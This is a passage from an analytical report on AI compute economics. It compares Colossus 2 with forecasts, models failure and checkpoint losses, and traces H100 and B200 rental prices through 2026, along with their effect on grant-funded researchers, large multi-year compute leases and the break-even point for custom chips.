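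Epoch AI also estimated that owning a one-gigawatt site with Blackwell chips costs $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital, staff, maintenance and tax. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing hardware lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. On Epoch AI's assumptions, electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total, but Foxconn expects it to cost more than twice as much.

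The first phase of Colossus 2 had the computing power of about 1,160 H100s per megawatt. At that density, $8.5 billion a year comes to 83 cents an hour for each H100's worth of compute, if the machine runs constantly. An actual H100 in constant use costs its owner about $1.64 an hour, even excluding staff and interest. An owner who builds a large site with new chips can therefore pay roughly half as much for the same compute as one who still runs H100s, which puts pressure on anyone renting out the older chips.

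### The extrapolation to 2030

Starting from Colossus, Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030. They described the method as simplistic and the results as rough. Their forecast for June 2026 can already be compared with what SpaceXAI built.

| | Forecast, June 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 | Forecast, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 300,000 | At least 440,000 | 2 million |
| Equivalent in H100s | 500,000 | 1.1 million | 20 million |
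| Power | 600 MW | 946 MW, hardware only | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | $35.8 billion, probably with buildings | $200 billion |

The leading site exceeded the forecast on every measure. Subtracting $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt for buildings and other non-hardware costs leaves $22 billion to $26 billion for hardware, at least 50% more than Pilz and colleagues expected. They had noted that using growth rates for company machines alone would give higher values. The computing power figures are not exactly comparable, because they counted 16-bit operations and Epoch AI counts 8-bit ones.

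The forecast includes $200 billion for hardware and $90 billion for buildings, which together come to $32 billion per gigawatt of total power. Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power converts to $27 billion to $32 billion per gigawatt of total power, so the forecast costs are plausible for a machine of that size.

A 90-day training run on the whole machine, at 40% of its peak speed, would perform 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is more than 100 times the compute of Grok 4 and close to the 5 × 10²⁸ that Epoch AI projected for 2030 in its 2022 simulation. Pilz and colleagues thought the supply of chips and money could probably keep up, and that finding 9 gigawatts of power in one place would be the hardest part.

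### The Top500 as a guide to growth

The Top500 has been a poor guide to how fast bespoke machines would improve, although Jones recommended it for that purpose. The speed of its leading machine grew by a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023, according to a study cited by Pilz and colleagues, compared with 2.5 a year for AI supercomputers. Over eight years, speed would increase 20-fold at the Top500 rate and 1,500-fold at the AI rate.

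Jones had good reason to look there in March 2022. Until mid-2023, the leading machines in Pilz and colleagues' dataset were government supercomputers such as Summit and Frontier. In the same month as Jones's article, Reed, Gannon and Dongarra (2022) described the fastest bespoke machines as government projects and warned that their cost was stretching the limits of US funding. Anyone who expected AI developers to depend on such machines would naturally expect slow growth. Companies then began spending far more than governments. The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of Colossus.

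The list also measures the wrong kind of speed for AI. It ranks machines by how quickly they solve linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, but developers train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which AI chips process much faster. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar scores on the Top500 test, 5.6 × 10¹⁷ and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic because Fugaku has no GPUs.

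Owners enter the list voluntarily, and companies have little reason to interrupt paying work to run the test. A newer ranking for less precise arithmetic has its own difficulties. For example, *SC'25 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) reports that a Japanese machine appeared on it twice, in sixth and tenth place, because its operators had run the test at two precisions.

Jones was right that growth in the Top500 was slowing. Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's organisers, acknowledged a severe slowdown in 2025. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) has a new leader, China's LineShine, but it is only about 20% faster than El Capitan, which had led since November 2024. LineShine has no GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that only 27 new machines entered the November 2026 list, the fewest since it began in 1993. The combined speed of all 500 had risen 4.4%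 in six months. Colossus 2 grew by about a third over roughly the same period.

The AI boom partly caused the slowdown. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the Top500's organisers attribute the shortage of new machines to AI companies buying up memory and other components. Slow growth in the Top500 can therefore be a sign that bespoke AI machines are growing quickly, the opposite of what Jones assumed.

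### Hardware failures

Jones also expected hardware failures to set the final limit. Rabinovitsj points out in *Resilient AI*, a Meta presentation, that one failed GPU can stop an entire training run. Developers therefore save the model's state at intervals (checkpointing). After a failure, they replace the broken part, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* takes its failure rate from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, which had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. That is about one failure every 3 hours, or one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate, a machine with 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes, and a machine with a million GPUs would have one every 3 minutes.

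Saving too often wastes time, and saving too seldom means repeating more work. If a save takes c hours, the machine saves every t hours and it has f failures an hour, then

share of time lost = c ÷ t + f × t ÷ 2

because a failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when t = √(2c ÷ f). Epoch AI estimates that each save of Llama took 2.5 seconds, so the best interval was about four minutes and the loss 2.1%.

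The formula leaves out restart time, which Epoch AI estimates at about five minutes for Llama. This delay hardly matters when failures are three hours apart but becomes serious on larger machines.

| GPUs | Time between failures | Lost to saves and repeated work | Lost to five-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5.3% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 17% | 63% |

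Epoch AI puts the limit for Meta's method of saving to ordinary storage at about 70 million GPUs, where failures would come as fast as the machine could save. That looks far too high, because at 600,000 GPUs failures would already be five minutes apart and the machine would spend half its time restarting. If its chips failed as often as Meta's H100s, a run on 440,000 chips, the number in Colossus 2 in June 2026, would fail about every seven minutes and lose about 40% of its time to restarts. Without a better method, Jones's limit would be close.

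A faster method is to keep copies of each GPU's data in the memory of other GPUs and have spare servers running to replace any that fail. Llama needed 4 gigabytes of saved data per GPU, which would take about a third of a second to send to four others. Epoch AI calculates that in 60-day runs on 1,000 GPUs, two copies would both be lost once in 533 runs, and three copies once in about 2 billion. A machine with a million GPUs would need around 480 spare servers, or 0.4% of its servers, even if each repair took a day. Epoch AI concludes that failures would then set no practical limit on scale. Google used a similar method for Gemini, though Epoch AI knew of no other developer that had demonstrated it.

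Actual training runs have become more reliable as they have grown. Lockwood lists an uptime of 59% for Meta's OPT-175B, which ran on about 1,000 A100s in 2021, and 90% for Llama 3, which ran on 16,000 H100s in 2024. Gemini's uptime was 85% to 97%. Saving checkpoints, repeating lost work and five-minute restarts explain about half of the 10% that Llama 3 lost, and maintenance may account for some of the rest. All these runs used much smaller systems than the machines of 2026, and the failure rate behind Epoch AI's calculation comes from a single cluster.

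Failures still make large machines more expensive to run. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, writes that training at a new scale exposes faults nobody has seen before, which automatic systems cannot handle, so specialists have to watch the machine day and night. At 90% uptime, each useful hour of an owned machine costs 11% more than it would without interruptions.

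## 2023 to 2026: rental prices fall, then rise, and what that does to fixed budgets

A fixed budget bought between a fifth and a half less rented compute in October 2026 than in January, depending on the price source, and switching to a newer chip did not make up for the loss. In 2022, Jones had assumed that cloud prices would keep falling, so that renters' training runs could at least grow slowly, and this seemed correct until late 2025.

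### The long fall

In *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2018) built price indexes for Amazon's cloud and found that the price of computing fell by about 7% a year from 2009 to 2016, and faster after 2014 as competition grew. This was good evidence for Jones's picture of exponentially falling prices, but at 7% a year a flat budget takes more than nine years to buy twice as much.

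The H100's rental price fell much faster than those of earlier chips. *H100 prices are melting UP*, from the AI engineering newsletter Latent.Space, dates the first H100 deliveries to October 2022 and recalls an article the newsletter ran two years later. In that article, Eugene Cheah of the start-up Featherless AI put the price at $8 an hour during the shortage and $2 by October 2024. Cheah explained that companies had reserved more chips than they needed and were reselling the time, while fewer start-ups were training large models from scratch.

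Rents stayed low through most of 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the low point for one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025. At 40% of peak speed, $10 million buys 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at $8 an hour and 8.4 × 10²⁴ at $1.70. In about two years, the amount of compute the same budget could buy on the same chip grew nearly fivefold. This comparison overstates the price drop, because $8 was for scarce short-term rentals and $1.70 was for a one-year commitment, but it is still the strongest evidence in the record for Jones's argument.

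Most people in the market expected Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were then arriving in large numbers, to push H100 rents down further.

### The reversal

Prices rose instead. One-year H100 contracts passed $2 an hour in late January 2026 and reached $2.35 in March, almost 40% above the low. SemiAnalysis was helping AI companies look for chips at the time and found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU. When it asked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers had none.

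| Date | H100 price per hour | What the price measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $8 | Short-term rental in the shortage |
| October 2024 | $2 | Short-term rental |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts |
| January 2026 | Just under $2 | Silicon Data's rental index |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| August 2026 | $3.38 | Median of advertised prices |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals |
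| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median of advertised prices |
| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | "Implied" price |

List prices followed. The cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% in the spring and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Tunguz (2026), a venture investor. Amazon charged $5.19 an hour in August for H100s booked in advance for short periods and $5.97 in October, as Westenberg (2026), in *Is Compute the New Oil?*, reports. Nebius, another cloud company, put up its on-demand prices on 1 October. Asianet Newsable (2026) gives the details:

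| Chip | Nebius price before October | From 1 October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

Customers with old contracts faced the increase when they renewed. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors on 17 November that some were paying up to twice their original rate for H100s and other chips of that generation. She had an incentive to pick a striking example, since cloud companies have more reason to buy Nvidia's chips when rents are high. SemiAnalysis had found customers renewing in the spring at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, which was already remarkable for hardware that old.

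### Why the figures disagree

The two mid-October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower one is an index of completed rentals at specialist GPU clouds (often called neoclouds) and gives more weight to large rentals. The other is 29% higher and is the median of 36 prices advertised by 34 providers, large and small.

Part of the gap exists because big customers negotiate, and SemiAnalysis says that most GPU rental is under private contracts of six months or more. Surveys of listings count advertised prices even if nobody pays them. Providers also rarely change on-demand prices. They set a price, watch how many of their chips are in use, and raise it only when they are confident that the chips will stay rented. An advertised price can therefore stay the same for months while market prices change, then jump.

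Even transaction data can be hard to reconcile. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report on data from the price tracker Ornn, says that H100 rents fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices climbed steeply over the same months. Prices for short rentals and one-year contracts may have moved in opposite directions for a few weeks, but that is hard to explain when on-demand capacity had sold out.

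H100 rents rose 54% between January and October according to the same Russian report, and 35% according to Asianet Newsable, which also cited Ornn's data. Both were reporting on a 23 October post by Sternstein (2026) in *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). One chart in the post showed how far rents had risen since January. The other showed that rents were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if each chip had lost value evenly over six years.

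The Russian report lists price rises since January of 9% for the A100 and 143% for the H200. These are the two ends of Sternstein's depreciation range, so they probably come from the wrong chart. On the correct chart, the H200 had risen 160% and the B200 120%. The price level also supports the lower figure. A 35% rise from $2 gives $2.70, close to the $2.74 price of completed rentals in mid-October, while a 54% rise gives $3.08.

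Sternstein's employer has a stake in the data. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, a16z's crypto fund led a $33 million investment in Ornn in June 2026. Ornn also earns money by matching start-ups with cloud companies that have spare chips. SemiAnalysis brokers deals too. Silicon Data does not, but exchanges plan to list futures on its index and on Ornn's, and futures attract more customers when prices swing. Regulators had not yet approved any of these contracts.

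List prices, renewals and rival indexes all moved the same way, so the rise is well supported, but any single percentage for it is doubtful. An earlier edition of a16z's *Charts of the Week* warned that rental terms differ too much for truly standard prices. S&P Global Energy, which has long published reference prices for oil and gas, started publishing daily prices for four Nvidia chips late in 2026, and these may eventually settle some of the disagreements.

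### What a dollar buys

Renters have usually got cheaper compute by moving to a newer chip. Nvidia rates the B200 at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and the H100 at 989 trillion. (These are "dense" speeds; Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high, which apply only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros.) At 2.3 times the speed, the B200 makes compute cheaper only if it rents for less than 2.3 times the price of an H100.

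Whether it did so in January is unclear. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), another Russian report, cites Silicon Data's prices of just under $2 for the H100 and just under $5 for the B200, a ratio of 2.5. Ornn's B200 prices were much lower. Tunguz reports $2.31 in early March and $4.95 in late April. According to the Russian report on Ornn's data, the low was 23% below the January price. If $2.31 was that low, the B200 cost about $3 in January, and a 120% rise from there gives about $6.60 in October. The January and October prices are both estimates, and the 23% comes from a report that probably misread one of its charts.

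The next table shows how much compute $10 million buys at 40% of peak speed.

| Prices used | H100 per hour | B200 per hour | FLOP from H100s | FLOP from B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, Silicon Data | $2.00 | $5.00 | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
| January, B200 estimated from Ornn | $2.00 | $3.00 | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 10.8 × 10²⁴ |
| August, Silicon Data | $3.00 | $5.65 | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
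| August, median advertised | $3.38 | $6.22 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| October, B200 estimated from Ornn | $2.74 | $6.60 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |
| October, Nebius list price | $4.50 | $8.50 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |

The August advertised prices come from the research firm AIMultiple by way of Akash Network (2026), a company that runs a marketplace for computing.

At Silicon Data's prices, the better of the two chips provided 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in January and 5.7 × 10²⁴ in August, or 20% less. At Ornn's prices, it provided 10.8 × 10²⁴ in January and 5.2 × 10²⁴ in October, a drop of just over half. A renter who used H100s in January and B200s later in the year also got 20% to 31% less compute.

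It is unclear whether the newer B200 was a better deal than the H100 by autumn. Per FLOP, it was about 17% cheaper at Nebius's list prices but slightly more expensive on the Ornn estimate. SemiAnalysis observed that H100s could still offer the best value for training, which helped keep their price up. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November prices of $9.52 for the B200 and $2.95 for the H100, which would make a FLOP about 40% more expensive on the B200. However, its prices for Blackwell chips are far above those of other trackers, and it does not name the index it uses.

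Owners were mostly unaffected, because the cost of H100s bought in 2023 doesn't change with rental prices. For the five-year H100 in the earlier worked example, the utilisation at which owning breaks even with renting falls from 82% at a rental price of $2 an hour to 60% at $2.74.

### Demand, memory and hoarding

The most common explanation for the rise is that people were using AI models much more. SemiAnalysis points to image and video generation and to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $30 billion in one quarter. Tunguz notes that jumps in the B200's price tended to coincide with major model releases, though developers release models so often that many jumps would fall near a release by chance.

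Rents rose even as the price of tokens fell, by nearly 60% since May according to Kress. Both can happen because a chip that produces more tokens per hour can earn its renter more even when each token sells for less. If demand is the main cause of the higher rents, they should stay high for as long as usage grows faster than the supply of chips. SemiAnalysis thought rents could rise much further, because it estimated that AI tools could be worth five to ten times what customers paid for them.

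The main alternative explanation is supply shortages. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. The prices of data-centre space and gas turbines also rose, so electricity was probably part of the problem. Easing these shortages depends on new factories and power plants, which take years to build. The shortages also raise the price of new servers, which makes buying less useful as a way to avoid high rents.

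The H200's rental price rose by 160%, while the H100's rose by 35%. The two chips do 16-bit arithmetic at the same speed, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of memory, so the gap between the price increases suggests that renters mainly wanted chips to serve customers. A memory shortage would explain the gap nearly as well, since expensive memory makes a chip that already has plenty of it more valuable.

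Hoarding made the shortage worse. AI developers renewed leases on old H100s, which kept those chips off the market. Customers with on-demand chips would not give them up, and cloud companies ordered hardware early to avoid later price rises. SemiAnalysis called this self-reinforcing. Hoarding can also make prices fall quickly, because people who hold more than they need will try to sell as soon as they expect a drop.

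There were signs of this in November. The US government tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. Asian cloud companies lost customers and looked for American ones. The price of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). That was still 58% more than a year earlier.

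Other sellers were struggling too. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. NOWnews' Chinese-language summary, *AI算力市場變天？*, reports that Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. Cheah, who had written about the 2024 collapse, signed leases of three to five years on Blackwell chips at up to 20% below October's average, and an executive at another company reported drops of 30% to 40%. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. As in 2024, some of the sellers were AI companies trying to pass on capacity they had committed to.

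The fall weakens the case for Bank of America's spring forecast that demand would exceed supply through 2029. But a few weeks of falling prices, partly caused by a change in US policy, are weak evidence of a lasting reversal, and prices had already recovered slightly by the time of the report. The drop was also mostly in the newest chips. The rental price of the H100, which someone on a small budget is more likely to rent, rose 2.1% in the last full week of November, according to EconoTimes.

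### Researchers on grants

University groups on grants, the renters Jones's argument fits best, lost more than a quarter of their buying power between January and October 2026. A $1 million grant would have paid for 500,000 hours on an H100 at January's price of $2 an hour, but only 365,000 at October's $2.74. At 40% of peak speed, that is a drop from 7.1 × 10²³ to 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or from about 2.3 to 1.7 times the compute used to train GPT-3. A group that had budgeted for falling prices would have fallen even further short of its plan.

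A grant that pays out year by year also fits badly with a three-year minimum contract. A group renting even 64 H100s would commit to about $4 million over three years at the March contract price. Small companies face the same terms. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* quotes an executive of the cloud company Neysa, who says that customers renewing one-year H100 contracts were paying 50% to 70% more. Many now signed for at least three years to protect themselves against further increases, and some ordered their own chips. His company benefits from long contracts, but his account is plausible because customers had watched prices climb all year.

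Many academics depend on whatever machines their university owns. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower, and only a tenth had access to H100s, two years after the chip came out. The sample is small, and people who feel short of compute may be more likely to respond.

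Governments can build machines for researchers to share, and this has worked better than renting on a flat budget. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading public machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. Performance per dollar grew much more slowly, so public spending on these machines must have grown by nearly 50% a year. Jones doubted that grants would keep rising substantially, but funding for public supercomputers kept rising at that rate.

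Public supercomputers did not grow fast enough to keep up with those of companies, which grew by a factor of 2.7 a year. At these rates, the gap widens by a factor of about eight in six years. AI researchers also get only a share of the computing time on public machines. El Capitan, for example, is mainly for simulating nuclear weapons.

The United Kingdom built Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer specifically for AI, at the University of Bristol. It opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. The government put £225 million (roughly $300 million) into it. Renting as many H100s around the clock would cost $95 million a year at January's price and $131 million at October's. The machine therefore cost the same as 3.1 years of rent at January's price or 2.3 years at October's, not counting its electricity and staff.

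The UK spent more than twice Jones's £100 million on Isambard-AI. One project using the whole machine for 90 days at 40% of peak speed could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than it took to train GPT-4 in 2023 and about a thirtieth of what it took to train Grok 4. In practice, many projects share the machine.

The United States has relied more on gifts and existing machines. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics computing time and data. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, with time on government supercomputers and contributions from companies, including $20 million in cloud credits pledged by Microsoft. At October's price for completed rentals, those credits would pay for about 830 H100s for one year, but at a large provider's list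 price they would pay for far fewer. Credits in dollars, like grants, also buy less computing time when rents rise.

The European Union's plan is the most ambitious. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips that companies and researchers would share. At $60,700 per chip, the figure from the earlier example, the hardware for one site would cost about $6 billion. That is more than a fifth of the fund, so the plan needs private investors, who will want paying customers on the machines. Each site would have less than a quarter as many chips as Colossus 2 had in June 2026.

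## 2020 to 2026: supercomputers leased to one customer and chips designed for one buyer

The largest developers avoid most of the swings in rental prices by signing multi-year contracts, often for machines that a provider builds for them alone. OpenAI's contract with Oracle costs roughly 1.6 times as much as owning the machines would, but less than short-term renters paid in late 2026. In return, the developer usually has to pay even if it stops needing the machines.

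### Microsoft's machine for OpenAI

Cloud and bespoke computing had begun to merge two years before Jones wrote about them. In 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs exclusively for OpenAI, and claimed that it would rank among the five fastest machines on the Top500. The machine fits both categories because OpenAI helped design it for training its own models, but used it as a customer of Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

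Microsoft also offered the same chips and networks to Azure customers who did not need a whole supercomputer, so it could spread the fixed cost of the design over many customers. A developer that builds one machine for itself pays all of that cost.

### Who loses if demand falls

Current contracts are far larger, and they divide the risk in different ways.

| Customer and provider | Price | Term | Owner of the chips | Who loses if demand falls |
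|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Oracle | $300 billion for 4.5 GW | About five years | Oracle | Oracle after the term, or sooner if OpenAI cannot pay |
| Anthropic and Broadcom (Google's TPUs) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | For the first gigawatt, a company set up to own them | Anthropic, then Broadcom and the lenders |
| Anthropic and Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon | Anthropic |
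| Anthropic and SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 | SpaceX | SpaceX |

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025) describes the first contract as part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. The 4.5 gigawatts are in addition to the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Abilene, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*, so a developer can evidently train a leading model on a leased machine.

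Oracle rents many of its buildings for much longer than five years. TechRadar's *Oracle reportedly signs major huge cloud data center deals* quotes a company filing that lists $248 billion of future leases as of November 2025, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. When a five-year customer leaves, Oracle still owes at least ten years of rent on such a building. CoreWeave also leases space for 15 years or more and sublets it for shorter periods. The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* reports that some investors compare it to the troubled office company WeWork.

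Anthropic carries most of the risk in its own contracts. In a draft prospectus from September 2026, the company said it expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. About 80% of that could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum it promised Google or Amazon, it pays the difference.

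Anthropic's public filing a month later covered more deals, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts their total at between $782 billion and $807 billion. That total includes upper limits and estimates as well as guaranteed minimums, so it is more than Anthropic is certain to owe.

SpaceX owns xAI's Colossus machines, and in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use part of them. Either party could end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. The companies have since enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, and Anthropic can give notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

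If Anthropic leaves, SpaceX will still have to pay for the machines. SpaceX's capital spending on AI was $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of the company's revenue that quarter (Business Today, 2026, *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*). SpaceX can also give notice, which would leave Anthropic three months to find hundreds of thousands of chips elsewhere. If rents rise, SpaceX can use that threat to demand more money.

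xAI built the Colossus machines to train its own models. SpaceX now earns most of its AI revenue by renting out capacity, including to Google, which reportedly pays around $920 million a month even though it designs its own chips. Owning a machine and using it have become separate businesses even at the company that came closest to Jones's idea of a bespoke builder.

### Why developers lease

Building 4.5 gigawatts at Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt would cost about $171 billion. Because OpenAI is leasing the capacity, Oracle and its lenders have to provide most of that money.

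Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That would pay for building about 3.5 gigawatts of supercomputers, with no money left to run them. Anthropic had already contracted for 3.5 gigawatts by early 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), and it has signed many more contracts since.

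A customer that leases computing capacity may still have to raise capital. Oracle told investors that the vast majority of its contracts involve payment in advance, hardware that the customer supplies, or something similar, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*. A customer that supplies its own chips is mainly leasing a building and power.

Getting computing capacity quickly may matter more than its price. A site with a large power connection, permits and a construction team is hard to replace, and different companies control the good ones. For one group of data centres, Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack are using five sites at once, most of them from other developers, instead of waiting for one company to prepare them all. An AI company that runs short of capacity while it waits has to rent at short notice, which Anthropic says usually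 costs more per unit.

The 90-day notice in the SpaceX contract also protects Anthropic against ageing chips. A five-year lease gives very little protection because it covers most of a chip's useful life. Some of Anthropic's commitments are longer still. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, lists a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, long enough for several generations of chips. Under that lease, Anthropic would have long-term rent to pay, as Oracle and CoreWeave do.

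The customer also becomes dependent on its suppliers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, distribute its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that its business could suffer if any of them cut back its compute or raised the price. It says it is moving towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly. This would make it less dependent on their clouds but expose it to more of the risks that an owner bears.

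### What a leased chip costs per hour

OpenAI's contract with Oracle works out at about $3.30 per chip-hour under simple assumptions. The $300 billion comes to $60 billion a year, or $13.3 million a year for each of the 4,500 megawatts. The first phase of Colossus 2 had about 460 Blackwell chips per megawatt. At that density, the price is

$13.3 million ÷ (460 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $3.30 per chip-hour

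Short-term rents for a B200, also a Blackwell chip, ran from about $5.65 to $8.50 an hour between August and October 2026, so OpenAI seems to pay 40% to 60% less.

The true discount is probably smaller, because the calculation assumes that all 4.5 gigawatts run for the full five years. If the sites open steadily over the first two years, OpenAI gets only 80% of that capacity on average, and the price rises to $4.13 per chip-hour. If the 4.5 gigawatts also include cooling and other losses, as site totals often do, the price rises again to between about $5 and $5.80. Oracle will install Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, which each use more power and do more work, so their price per chip-hour will be higher.

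OpenAI signed the contract in September 2025, before rents rose. In January 2026 a B200 rented for between $3 and $5 an hour, so the contract may have offered little or no discount when it was new. The later rise in rents, which hurt people on fixed budgets, made the contract look cheap.

Other contracts suggest that the estimate is about right. Forkast reports that Anthropic is paying $10 billion over six years for 133 megawatts in Norway, or $12.5 million per megawatt a year. CoreWeave earns less, about $9.2 million a year per megawatt in use. IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) attributes that figure to the short seller Jim Chanos, and CoreWeave's own revenue and power figures give almost the same result. CoreWeave's fleet includes older chips, and some of its contracts date from when rents were low.

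The SpaceX contract is harder to convert to a price per chip-hour. Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute* gives about 220,000 GPUs, which would make the original price $7.80, but the payment also covered part of Colossus 2. If Anthropic had rented every chip at both sites in June 2026, it would have paid about $2.60. The true price is between the two, since SpaceX was training its own model on Colossus 2 at the time.

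Epoch AI estimates that owning a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, so OpenAI's $13.3 billion is about 1.6 times the cost of owning. The ratio would be 2 if the sites open gradually. In return, OpenAI doesn't have to raise the money or run the site. Over five years it pays $67 billion per gigawatt, far more than the $38 billion that a site costs to build. Oracle can therefore recover much of its investment even if the chips are worthless at the end, provided OpenAI keeps paying.

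### Chips designed for one buyer

A developer that needs enough compute can go further and have its own chip designed. The chip may cost less than a GPU because the buyer no longer pays Nvidia's profit margin and can leave out features it does not need. Against that, it has to pay for the design, test production and software before it has a single useful chip. The break-even volume is

number of chips = design cost ÷ (price of the GPU replaced × share of that price saved)

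The next table uses an illustrative design cost of $1 billion and an assumed GPU price of $30,000. The last column shows how late the chip can be before ordinary GPU progress, a factor of 1.49 a year, cancels the saving.

| Saving per chip | Chips needed to break even | Cost of the GPUs replaced | Delay that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 333,000 | $10 billion | 3 months |
| 30% | 111,000 | $3.3 billion | 11 months |
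| 50% | 67,000 | $2 billion | 21 months |

If a custom chip saves 30%, it pays for itself only when it replaces at least $3.3 billion of GPUs, about 25 times the budget at which Jones thought building a supercomputer became worthwhile. The developer must also pay for a new design every few years to keep up. But a single one-gigawatt site can hold several hundred thousand chips, so the largest developers easily reach the necessary volume, and delay is a bigger danger to them than the cost of the design.

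Google has the longest record of designing its own AI chips. By Cottier and colleagues' estimates for the TPU v4, Google would recover a $1 billion design cost after making 100,000 to 145,000 chips instead of buying equivalent GPUs. Anthropic alone agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million TPUs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*.

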